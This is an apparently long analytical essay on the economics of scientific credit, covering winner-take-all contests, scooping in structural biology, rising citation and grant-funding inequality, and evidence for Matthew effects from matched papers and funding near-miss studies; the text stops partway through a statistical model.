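Suppose that anyone can spend a year doing ordinary work, which pays $40,000 and is worth the same amount to society, or spend it trying to make a hit record. Nobody knows in advance how good their record will be, and every value from zero to $1 million is equally likely. Listeners buy only the best record, and its maker receives its full value. With $n$ contestants, the best record is worth $n/(n+1)$ million dollars on average. Each contestant has a chance of $1/n$ of making it and therefore expects to earn

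$$\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

million dollars. But the last person to join raises the expected value of the best record by only

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

million dollars.

| Contestants | Each one's expected earnings | Value added by the last to join | Ordinary work given up by all | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
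| 4 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 |
| 5 | $167,000 | $33,000 | $200,000 | $633,000 |
| 10 | $91,000 | $9,000 | $400,000 | $509,000 |
| 24 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $960,000 | $0 |

The fifth contestant expects to earn $167,000 and gives up only $40,000, so it makes sense to join. But joining adds just $33,000 to the expected value of the best record, less than the $40,000 of ordinary work that society loses. The rest of the fifth contestant's expected earnings comes from reducing the other four's chances of winning. People keep joining until there are 24 contestants, each of whom expects only to break even. By then they have given up $960,000 of ordinary work to produce a record with an expected value of $960,000, so society gains nothing from the contest on average.

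The overpayment of a contestant is usually larger than the loss to society. A reader commenting on the blog post *Arsenic and Gold Medals* (The Big Questions, 2010) considered an athlete who receives $2 million for adding $0.1 million of value and who could have produced $0.5 million in another job. The athlete is overpaid by $1.9 million, but most of that is money another athlete would have won. Society loses the $0.4 million of extra output the athlete would have produced in the other job.

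In the record example, everyone judges the odds correctly. According to a review on LibraryThing, Frank and Cook thought that a common human weakness for gambling attracted still more people to real contests.

Contestants can also waste money after they join. Suppose two singers have equal chances of winning $1 million, and either can raise her chance to 70 percent by spending $100,000 on publicity if the other spends nothing. Each singer is better off spending the money whatever the other does. If both spend it, their chances are equal again and they have lost $200,000 between them. Cook and Frank called such spending "mutually offsetting" and proposed what they called positional arms control. Their examples included steroid bans in sport, limits on the tax deductibility of executive pay, and progressive income taxes. In 2013, Frank and Cook also argued for cooperative agreements to reduce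 the top prizes.

In the record example, an 80 percent tax on the winner's prize would reduce the number of contestants from 24 to four, the number that gives society the largest net gain. A flat tax on all income would not reduce the number of contestants, because it would cut the pay from ordinary work in the same proportion.

The example of the singers is unfair to competition because they cannot improve their records by working harder. FEE's *Confusion over Our "Winner-Take-All" Society* (2019) objects that competition makes people more productive, which benefits others. Edward Lazear and Rosen studied a similar effect in 1981, in a model of firms that use prizes to get more effort from their workers. With an 80 percent tax, the four remaining singers might barely rehearse. Talent is not fixed either. People practise because they hope to win, and those who lose can use what they have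 learned in other work.

The strength of this objection depends on what the extra effort produces. If laboratories compete by running better experiments, everyone who uses the results benefits, whereas effort spent on hiring publicists mostly cancels out. Frank and Cook's case is weakest where a contest improves the work, and a single tax on top incomes applies to both kinds of effort alike.

The Cato Institute raised a different objection to Frank's later writing on wasteful consumption, that rich people's spending provides income for others. This does not show that the spending is efficient, since the people who supply luxuries could have earned a living by producing something else. Frank and Cook thought some of those other jobs, such as teaching and engineering, were short of talent. If teachers are worth more to society than their pay, the record example understates the loss when would-be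 teachers try to become stars.

### The priority rule

Unlike the singers, scientists rarely receive the full value of what they discover. If the best record were worth 50 times what its maker earned, the ideal number of contestants would be 34, but the contest would still attract only 24. A winner-take-all contest can therefore attract too few people when the public benefits are large enough, which is one reason to subsidise research even if scientists already compete fiercely.

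Once a discovery is public, anyone can use it, so its discoverer cannot easily charge for it. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) contrasted scientists, who add to public knowledge, with technologists, who seek private income from their discoveries. The priority rule gives credit to the scientist who first makes a discovery public. A scientist who keeps a result secret gets no credit for it, and someone else may publish it first. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) therefore described the rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure.

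The rule also explains why credit might fall sharply between first and second place. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) attributed this to a problem of verification, according to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025). Once one team has published, a second team cannot prove that it would have reached the result without that paper. It might therefore get little credit even if it worked independently, as in the multiple discoveries that Merton studied. Economists have often assumed in their models that the second team gets none at all.

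### What the losing team gets

That assumption is hard to test. Two papers on the same subject may ask different questions, and teams that lose a race may abandon their work without leaving a public trace. Hill and Stein avoided much of this problem by studying structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if none does.

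Hill and Stein counted a team as scooped if it had already uploaded its structure to the archive when the archive released a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein. The scooped team had therefore finished its structure without seeing the rival's, and would probably have been first without that rival. Hill and Stein treated proteins as similar if their amino-acid sequences matched by at least 50 percent. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

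In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its experimental data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team did, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

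Among teams that had finished their work, scooped projects received on average 21 percent fewer citations over five years than winning projects. Winning projects averaged 28.8 citations, which implies about 22.8 for the losers, or 44 percent of the combined total. Losing teams were also 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88 percent of which published.

Twenty-eight percent of winning teams came from universities ranked in the world's top 50, compared with 22 percent of losing teams, so the races were not decided entirely by chance. But adjusting for the teams' records and affiliations hardly changed the results, and the winners' and losers' structures scored almost the same on two technical measures of quality. Hill and Stein also left out races in which the releases were less than two weeks apart, and including these near-ties would probably have made the split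 more even.

Most of the difference in citations came from where the papers were published. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Among the scooped papers that appeared in top journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival structure became public, and about 60 percent had already been accepted. Editors of these journals seem to reject almost all papers submitted after a rival's structure is public, so publication in a top journal is much closer to winner-take-all than citations are.

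The penalty also grew with the delay. Citations did not differ when the two structures came out within a month of each other, but losers delayed by about eight months received half as many as winners. Some of this may reflect the teams' own decisions, since weaker or less determined teams may have taken longer to publish.

Teams scooped earlier in a project had more time to respond. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's became public. Those that continued took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after uploading, and more often studied several structures or the protein's function. Their citation penalty was 28 percent, but this figure excludes teams that gave up before uploading. Those teams' losses are unknown, and the assumption that losers get nothing may be closer to the truth for them.

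Structural biologists who answered a survey overestimated both the citations lost by scooped papers and the chance of being scooped. The 822 respondents predicted on average that a scooped paper would receive 41 citations for every 100 that went to the winner, or 29 percent of the total, while the actual share was 44 percent. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the actual figure was 3 percent for all projects and 8 percent for those most like the survey's hypothetical case. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences "are catastrophic when they're probably not". Only 9 percent of the people invited took part in the survey, and those most worried about being scooped may have been more likely to respond.

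### Speed and quality

Even a modest advantage for the winner can make scientists rush. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled a scientist who must decide how long to work on a project before publishing. The expected reward is

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\big[\pi\theta_1+(1-\pi)\theta_2\big]$$

Here $m$ is the time spent, $P$ is the project's potential importance, and $Q(m)$ is the quality of the work. $\pi$ is the scientist's chance of finishing first, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the shares of credit for first and second place, and $r$ measures how much a delay reduces the value of the reward. Working longer improves quality but makes it more likely that a rival publishes first.

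Suppose that a few more months would make a paper 10 percent better but reduce the chance of winning the race from 50 to 30 percent. With the measured split of 56 to 44, the scientist's expected share of credit falls from 50 to 47.6 percent. The improvement more than makes up for this, so waiting is better if the delay has no other drawbacks. With the split of 71 to 29 that structural biologists expect, the share falls to 41.6 percent, and publishing at once is better. Exaggerated fears of losing the race could therefore make scientists rush even though the actual penalty is moderate.

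In Hill and Stein's model, important projects attract more competitors, so scientists rush them most and do them worst. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from features that were known before the work began. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and scientists completed their structures more than two months faster. These structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of precision and fit to the experimental data.

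To test whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive government funding to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen as sharply with a protein's potential in these groups as in others, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment, they randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a more competitive project. This supports the view that competition causes rushing, although what scientists say in a survey may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

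Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but often had to run new experiments to do so. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 for each repeated structure. Frank and Cook were concerned about this kind of waste, which occurs here even though the prize is far from winner-take-all. In return, other scientists could use important structures about two months sooner, which may have been quite valuable when a protein was needed to develop a drug.

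### Single contests and accumulated advantage

A winner-take-all contest can happen once, without any accumulation. Even if the 24 people competing to make a hit record never compete again, the winner takes the whole prize. Accumulation can also occur without a single winner, as in the Pólya urn, where both colours can keep gaining balls indefinitely, and in Price's model, where thousands of papers share the citations. The two processes combine when winning one contest improves a person's chances in the next or increases the reward for winning it.

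Hill and Stein found some evidence of this in their study of scooped projects. They divided laboratories into high- and low-reputation groups by how many citations their past work and affiliations predicted. When two laboratories from the same group raced, the winner received about 55 percent of the citations. The winner's share was 65 percent when a high-reputation laboratory beat a low-reputation one, and 46 percent when the reverse happened. In these mismatched races, finishing first added 11 percentage points to either laboratory's share, while high-reputation winners received 19 points more than low-reputation winners.

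The quality measures were similar for both groups, so this looks like a Matthew effect. But status may not explain all of it, because the papers could have differed in ways those measures missed, such as how clearly they explained the protein's function.

Losing a race also seemed to affect later work. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers than scientists on winning teams. The gap was 34 percent for those with no more than seven years of publishing experience and 16 percent for the rest. Among the less experienced scientists, those on losing teams were also 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences during that time. After ten years the estimated effects were smaller and imprecise, partly because Hill and Stein could follow fewer races. It is therefore unclear whether losing one race has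 a lasting effect.

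## What citation records show

Hill and Stein could compare papers on the same protein because structural biologists archive their results before publishing them. Such close pairs are rare elsewhere in science, so most researchers who study citations count the citations each paper or author has received and measure how unequal the totals are. These counts cover millions of papers, but an author may be cited more because of better work, more work or a better-known name. To measure the effect of the name, a few researchers have looked for similar papers whose authors differ in standing, or for accidents that hid an author's name or moved a paper up a list.

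### The most-cited scientists

*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) analysed 26 million articles that 4 million authors published between 2000 and 2015 in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. After adjusting for inflation in citation counts, it found that the most-cited 1 percent of authors held 14 percent of all citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015, and that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Only about 15,000 of the articles were in computer and information sciences, according to the paper's supplementary tables, so the results may not apply to AI research.

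Access to prestigious journals is unequal too. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published 433,546 articles between 1992 and 2021. They divided these years into five periods and compared the most productive tenth of scientists in each of 15 disciplines with the rest. In every discipline and period, this tenth dominated the top 10 percent of journals, but the two groups differed much less in middle- and lower-ranked journals.

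Kwiek and Roszka concluded that top journals act as gates that help an elite reproduce itself. But their measure of productivity takes journal prestige into account, so scientists who publish in prestigious journals are more likely to count as top performers. They also measured where scientists published, which is only loosely related to how much credit those scientists received from others.

### How growth affects the figures

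Research teams grew during the years Nielsen and Andersen studied, and this can raise the top share by itself. Under full counting, every author receives all of a paper's citations, so a paper with 100 citations and ten authors adds 1,000 to the authors' combined total. Fractional counting divides the 100 citations among the ten authors. Nielsen and Andersen used both methods and also repeated the analysis without physics and astronomy, where some papers have thousands of authors. The top share still rose, from 14.7 to 19.6 percent under fractional counting.

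Fractional counting solves only part of the problem. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes one paper with each of ten students, and each paper receives 20 citations. The head has 200 citations and each student has 20 under full counting, or 100 and 10 under fractional counting. Either way, the head has ten times as many as each student, even if the students did most of the work. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) raised the possibility that senior researchers benefit from larger teams in this way. One of the two researchers told Aarhus University that larger teams could play a role, but that more research was needed to establish the link.

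An influx of new authors can also raise the top 1 percent's share of citations without giving anyone an advantage. Suppose a field has 10,000 authors, of whom 200 have 100 citations each and 9,800 have 10 each. The top 1 percent is 100 people, who hold 8.5 percent of the citations. If 10,000 newcomers then receive one citation each and the original authors' counts stay the same, the top 1 percent grows to 200 people, who hold 15.6 percent.

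The Gini coefficient depends on the average number of citations per paper. If equally good papers are cited at random and average one citation each, the coefficient is 0.52, because more than a third of them get none. With an average of ten citations, it falls to 0.18. Leaving out uncited papers also lowers it, from 0.52 to 0.25 in the first case. In simulations, growth in the total numbers of papers and citations lowers the Gini coefficient and several other measures of inequality. The growth of science could therefore have hidden part of a real increase in inequality, while the arrival of new authors could have exaggerated it.

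However, inequality has declined among scientists of the same generation, according to data on more than 5 million authors in 57 disciplines who started their careers between 1986 and 2008. Scientists have also become more likely to change rank within their generation, although those at the very top and bottom still rarely move. Both this and Nielsen and Andersen's result could be true if the gap between older and younger scientists has widened.

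### Large fields and their most-cited papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that publishing too many papers makes it harder for new ideas to succeed, because readers who can't keep up fall back on papers they already know, and new papers appear so quickly that none holds people's attention for long. Chu and Evans tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found, for example, that citations in electrical and electronic engineering became more concentrated as the field grew.

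| Papers published per year | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The bottom half's share in the first row is surprisingly large, which suggests that nearly every paper counted had received exactly one citation that year. Once the field was large enough for many papers to receive several citations a year, citations could be spread more unequally. The table is therefore weak evidence that readers had become more attached to famous papers.

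Chu and Evans also found that the most-cited papers keep their ranks longer in large fields. They compared the order of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Chance probably explains part of this difference. A paper that normally gets 10 citations a year can easily get 7 or 13 and change its rank, whereas one that normally gets 1,000 will usually stay within a few percent of that.

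Chance does not easily explain why some papers keep their citations. In fields with about 100,000 new papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received as many citations on average as they had the year before. Citations to papers just below them fell by about 17 percent, and citations to those from the fifth percentile down fell by nearly a quarter. If chance had determined the ranking, the top papers should have fallen most, because some of them would have been there only after a lucky year.

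New papers were less likely to reach the top 0.1 percent in large fields, but those that did got there faster. For papers published in 1980, the predicted median time to reach the top was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. A slow climb fits preferential attachment, in which readers find a paper through earlier citations. A paper that reaches the top within a year must have attracted attention in some other way, perhaps through a well-known author or an obviously important result.

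Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The predicted share of papers with a positive score fell from 49 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 percent in fields with 100,000.

Large fields also tend to be older, which could account for these patterns. In a supplement, Chu and Evans describe how researchers in a new field might try several approaches until they settle on a productive one, which then attracts more people. In that case, a settled set of famous papers would cause a field's growth rather than result from it. Field size still had an effect after Chu and Evans adjusted for time, and even veteran scientists cited famous papers more often in years when their field published more. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

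### Concentration in computer science and AI

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.18 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. The Gini coefficient for citations received within a year was fairly steady at about 0.60 until it began to rise in 2017. It peaked at 0.69 and then fell slightly. Inequality among the keywords in abstracts also rose, from 0.26 to 0.33 over eight years, which means researchers were concentrating on fewer topics.

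Lu and colleagues link these changes to the Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's large language models are built on. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 percent that year to more than 55 percent in 2025. Of 918,862 moves that authors made between AI, systems and theory, 54 percent were into AI, so at most 46 percent could have been out of it. Mid-career authors who were fairly well established were the most likely to switch.

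The timing fits Lu and colleagues' explanation, but they had only limited citation data from before 2012. After 2017, the number of papers also grew, and AI papers replaced papers from subfields with different citation habits. Either change could affect the Gini coefficient even if AI researchers chose their references as before. The figures concern papers and topics, so they don't show whether well-known AI researchers receive more credit than others for similar work.

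Citations are also highly unequal within some parts of AI. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI systems. The papers had an average of 93.5 citations but a median of only 9, so a few heavily cited papers accounted for most of the total. About 70 percent had appeared since the beginning of 2023, so many had had little time to collect citations.

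Authors in the United States led 49 percent of the papers on AI bias, but the median American paper had 13 citations, compared with 21 for Canadian papers and 14 for British ones. The number of papers a country produced was not significantly correlated with how often they were cited. Among institutions, the Gini coefficient was 0.59 when Shrestha and colleagues counted every author's affiliation and 0.39 when they counted only first authors. Google had the largest share of authors in the general study of fairness, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell were more often first authors. Counting all authors can therefore overstate how much companies lead the research.

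AI researchers often read papers as preprints, either before the journal version or instead of it. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports that citations over five years were more unequal among preprints than among journal articles. One possible reason is that readers rely more on authors' names when no journal has accepted a paper. Another is that journals reject many papers that few people would have cited, which leaves citations more evenly spread among the papers they publish.

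### Similar papers by different authors

One way to look for unearned attention is to compare how often papers are cited with what they are about. In *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) compared how often researchers in one country cited another country's work with how similar the two countries' abstracts were. They used nearly 20 million papers from about 150 fields over nearly 35 years. Leading countries increasingly received more citations than the similarity of the abstracts would suggest, and other countries received fewer. But two abstracts can be similar even if one paper has much better data or reached the result several years earlier.

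Azoulay, Stuart and Wang used much closer matches to study appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. An appointment brings a large research budget as well as prestige, so they concentrated on articles published before it. They followed 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003, and looked for similar articles by 2,375 scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same areas. Both articles in a pair had to come from the same year and journal, with about the same number of authors and citations before the appointment. The two scientists also had to hold the same position in their author lists. About half of the appointees' articles, 3,636 out of 7,469, had a suitable match.

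A looser comparison would have exaggerated the effect. When Azoulay and colleagues compared articles published after the appointments, matching them mainly on the scientists' past success, appointees received about 12 percent more citations. Requiring both articles to be in the same journal removed more than a third of this advantage. Some of the remaining advantage could still have come from better equipment, students and advice.

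For articles published before the appointments, the overall effect was small and faded after the first year. Articles published two or more years before an appointment showed no clear gain. Those published in the year before it received about three more citations than their matches in the first year after the appointment, and 24 more over ten years. The matched articles received 68 citations on average, so the ten-year gain was 35 percent, enough to move an average article from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

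The increase was about twice as large for articles in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for articles that covered newer topics, drew on distant fields, or were by younger or less eminent appointees. This fits Merton's view that readers use an author's reputation when they find it hard to judge the work. Judging work may be getting harder in computer science, where Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence in their own assessments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025.

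The main difficulty is that the effect appears where the matching is least reliable. An article from the year before the appointment has had little time to collect citations, so a better article can look the same as its match. The selection committee, which consisted almost entirely of members of the National Academy of Sciences, may have recognised which recent work was important and appointed the scientists who wrote it. Azoulay and colleagues found that elite scientists were not behind the extra citations, but the committee may still have predicted what other scientists would later cite.

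An appointment may also increase citations to earlier work without changing anyone's opinion of it. The extra money lets a laboratory publish more, and readers of its new papers may then discover the old ones. But the comparison could also understate how much status matters across science, because the appointees were already successful and the scientists they were compared with had won prizes too. Citations to an unknown scientist's papers might change more if that scientist suddenly became famous.

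### A missing name

An accident in how the Internet Engineering Task Force listed proposals allowed a test with much larger differences in status. The organisation develops technical standards for the internet, and anyone can send it a proposal. It received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each, so few people could read them all. It sometimes shortened a proposal's author list to "et al.", which hid some of the names.

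Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) studied an organisation that publishes proposals, comparing cases where a well-known author's name was hidden with cases where an obscure author's name was hidden. The organisation published well-known authors' proposals more often, and they found that the names alone could account for as much as three-quarters of the gap. If it published 30 percent of proposals by well-known authors and 10 percent of those by others, for example, up to 15 of the 20 percentage points would come from the name.

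The effect disappeared among proposals that had already passed a first screening and received closer attention than usual. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Waguespack, Simcoe and Fleming, 2008) asked whether people favour well-known authors because they like status or because they use an author's identity as a shortcut to finding better ideas. The result for screened proposals supports the second explanation, since a liking for famous people should have influenced their readers too.

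Visible names also led to more discussion on the organisation's email lists and more rounds of revision. The extra comments may have improved well-known authors' proposals before the decision, so the difference in publication rates may reflect quality as well as status.

The test could apply only to proposals with several authors. It also measured whether a group of engineers accepted a document, rather than how often it was cited. In most fields, a published paper has already passed some kind of review, and readers can see which journal accepted it. This difference may be one reason the effect was so much larger here than in the study of Hughes appointments.

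### What prizes do to other people's work

The Hughes appointments may also have taken attention away from other scientists, which is closer to the second half of the verse from Matthew. *Status Spillovers* (Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, 2018) used subject keywords to find articles on topics close to those of future appointees. Citations to these articles fell substantially after the appointments, compared with citations to articles on other topics.

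A prize could have this effect if readers cite the winner as the representative of a topic and stop citing others. But the committee may have chosen topics at their peak, so interest in the neighbouring articles would have declined anyway. If the prize does shift citations from neighbours to winners, comparing the two groups directly would overstate what the winners gained, because moving five citations from one article to another creates a gap of ten.

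Farys and Wolbring (2021), in *Matthew Effects in Science and the Serial Diffusion of Ideas*, applied a similar method to Nobel prizes. They matched laureates' papers with others that had similar citation histories before the award, and found that the laureates' papers gained citations afterwards. Good matches are scarce for discoveries this important. The prize also publicises the discovery, so readers may cite it more often without caring who made it.

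### A paper's place on a list

Visibility can increase citations even when it doesn't come from an author's reputation. The preprint server arXiv announces new papers daily in the order authors submitted them. *Positional effects on citation and readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that astrophysics papers listed first had a median citation count 83 percent higher than papers further down the list.

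Much of this difference came from authors who deliberately submitted just after the daily deadline to get the top position. They may have done so for their best papers, or may have been better at promoting their work. Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that seemed to have reached first place by accident. These had a 44 percent advantage in astrophysics, and 38 and 71 percent in two branches of high-energy physics. However, submission times only hint at an author's intentions, so some of these papers may have been timed deliberately.

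The National Bureau of Economic Research announced its working papers in a weekly email. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found in *It's Good to Be First* that the order of the papers was effectively random, but those at the top were about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited. Many of the bureau's authors are already prominent, so the study does not show how a better position would affect an unknown economist.

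These results support the second part of Merton's theory, that a contribution has more influence when more people notice it. A famous name, like first place on a list, may lead people to read a paper they would otherwise have skipped. But any author can benefit from list order, whereas a famous author gets extra attention with every new paper.

### How much inequality status could explain

In 2015, the most-cited 1 percent of authors in Nielsen and Andersen's sample averaged about 26 times as many citations as everyone else. This gap is far larger than any of the measured effects could produce in one step. If authors' names had raised every citation count in the top group by 35 percent, the increase Azoulay and colleagues found for the most recent articles, removing that effect would lower the group's share of all citations from 21 to 16.5 percent. If a famous name doubled an author's citations,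 removing the effect would still leave the group with 11.7 percent, nearly 12 times an equal share.

The 35 percent figure is probably too high for most papers by already famous authors, since older articles gained little from an appointment. It could be too low for the difference between a famous author and an unknown one. If names explained three-quarters of the top group's excess over an equal share, as they may have for publication rates in internet standards, removing their effect would reduce the group's share to 6 percent. Status would then be the main cause of the inequality, but none of the studies of published papers found an effect this large.

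Small effects could also compound. It would take about 11 successive increases of 35 percent to multiply someone's citations by 26. A scientist might gain some of these through prizes, better positions and more prominent co-authors, and each could make the next more likely. Citation studies measure one increase at a time, so they cannot show how often such a series occurs. Some of these advantages also bring money and time for research, which can improve the work itself.

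Status effects are a less convincing explanation for the rise in inequality between 2000 and 2015. If the advantage of a famous name had stayed the same, it would have raised the top group's share equally in both years. For status alone to increase that share from 14 to 21 percent, it would have had to raise the top group's citations by 63 percent relative to everyone else's in 15 years, nearly twice the ten-year gain that appointees' most recent articles received. Larger teams and growing numbers of authors could have contributed to the increase even if readers relied on names no more than before, but Nielsen and Andersen did not establish how much either contributed.

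## What grant records show about early winners and near misses

Citation records cover only published papers, but funders also keep records of the applicants they reject. Researchers can therefore take two applicants with nearly the same review score, only one of whom won a grant, and follow both for years. This gives better evidence than citation counts of whether one early success makes the next more likely.

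### How concentrated the money is

The best long-run figures come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. The top 10 percent of its grant winners received 32 percent of its funding in 1985, 40 percent in 2010 and 37 percent in 2015 (*Relatively few NIH grantees get lion’s share of agency’s funding*, Science, 2017). *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) reports that the top 1 percent of investigators increased their share of project grant money from 8 percent in 1998 to nearly 10 percent. That increase was worth about $420 million in 2020, enough for 800 average grants. Funding was more unequal among institutions than among individuals, with the top tenth of institutions receiving about 70 percent of the money.

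These shares leave out everyone who applied and got nothing, so they understate the inequality among scientists who wanted NIH money.

Part of the increase in inequality came from people holding several grants at once. Inside Higher Ed reported that the share of NIH-funded researchers with three or more grants rose from 3.7 percent in 1991 to 11.3 percent in 2020. Michael Lauer, then in charge of NIH grants, told Research Professional News that well-funded scientists can quickly write competitive proposals when budgets rise fast, but early-career scientists cannot. His explanation fits the years from 1998 to 2003, when the NIH budget doubled and inequality grew, but it does not explain why inequality also rose sharply after the budget cuts of 2013.

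### Comparing applicants near the line

Early winners may do better than early losers only because reviewers picked the better scientists. A near-miss comparison avoids much of this problem. The researcher uses every applicant's score to find the funding line, the score at which the money ran out. She then checks that applicants just above and just below the line had similar records before the decision, and compares how the two groups did afterwards. If later success rises smoothly with the score except for a jump at the line, the award probably caused the jump, because nothing else changes abruptly there.

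The method assumes that these applicants fell on one side of the line or the other almost by chance. This is plausible because reviewers often disagree, and changing one reviewer could move a proposal several places in the ranking. The assumption fails if applicants can control their exact scores, or if a panel decides close cases using something the researcher cannot see, such as an applicant's reputation.

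Many funders do not follow the scores exactly. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants just above the line get a grant, and so do 10 percent of those just below it. Later, 24 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second win another grant. Being above the line raised later success by 4 percentage points, but it raised the chance of the first grant by only 80 points, so the estimated effect of the grant itself is

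$$\frac{24-20}{0.9-0.1}=5\ \text{percentage points}$$

Economists call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It needs the further assumption that being above the line affects a career only through the grant.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. A grant might matter less to a leading researcher who could easily find money elsewhere, or more to someone reviewers ranked near the bottom. The comparison also measures the combined effect of the award's money, prestige and encouragement, so it cannot isolate the effect of status.

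### Winning the next grant

The Dutch national research council's early-career competition suited this test unusually well because every winner had a higher score than every loser. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) followed recent PhDs who had applied for this grant, the €250,000 Veni. Of those in the two places just above the funding line, 26 percent later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those in the two places just below it. The success rate did not jump like this between other neighbouring ranks.

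The winners were also more likely to apply for the mid-career grant, with 59 percent applying compared with 40 percent of the near misses. The near misses were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad, so Bol and colleagues concluded that more of them had chosen not to compete.

These percentages imply that 44 percent of the winners who applied were successful, compared with 25 percent of the near misses. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent would have won. Their lower application rate accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or about 8 if we use the winners' success rate instead. The rest came from the winners' higher success rate. Bol and colleagues suggested that the earlier award may have impressed reviewers, but also that winners may have had more time and resources to write a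 good proposal.

After four years, the narrow winners had received €40,000 more than the near misses, and after eight years €180,000 more, counting four large Dutch and European grants but not the Veni itself. By 2018, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the near misses. The €180,000 is 40 percent of the €450,000 gap between the best and worst applicants. Bol and colleagues took this comparison as a sign that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in funding inequality, but differences between the applicants themselves could account for much of the other 60 percent.

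Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the test with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off because panels discussed the scores before deciding, so they estimated each cut-off and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it.

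| Applicants | Early winners who later won again | Early losers who later won |
|---|---|---|
| All funders, everyone | 26% | 15% |
| All funders, near the line | 20% | 18% |
| Luxembourg National Research Fund, near the line | 46% | 14% |
| Austrian Science Fund, near the line | 19% | 15% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research, near the line | 38% | 50% |

Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants disappeared near the funding line, which suggests that the gap came mainly from differences between winners and losers. Traag and colleagues put the remaining effect at about 3 points before rounding. They reported a p of 0.087, which in their Bayesian analysis means roughly a 9 percent probability that the true difference was zero or in the other direction. The evidence for an effect among applicants near the line is therefore fairly weak, and the effect is much smaller than the one in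 the Netherlands.

The results also differed greatly between funders. In Luxembourg the gap was 32 points, while in the Canadian health programmes the early losers did better, though not by a statistically significant margin. Among all Austrian applicants, whatever their scores, 16 percent of early winners and 23 percent of early losers later won a grant. An eLife reviewer pointed out that Traag and colleagues had not explained the Austrian result, and asked whether Austria had different rules for people who reapply or more competing funders.

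### Who applies again

To include applicants far from the funding line, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model in which each researcher has an unobserved "quality" that affects how soon they apply again, what scores they receive and how often others cite their papers. The model estimates quality from the scores and citations, then compares funded and unfunded researchers with the same estimated quality.

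It treats a new application as something that can happen at any time at a constant rate $a$. The probability that a researcher has applied again within $t$ years is then

$$P(t)=1-e^{-at}$$

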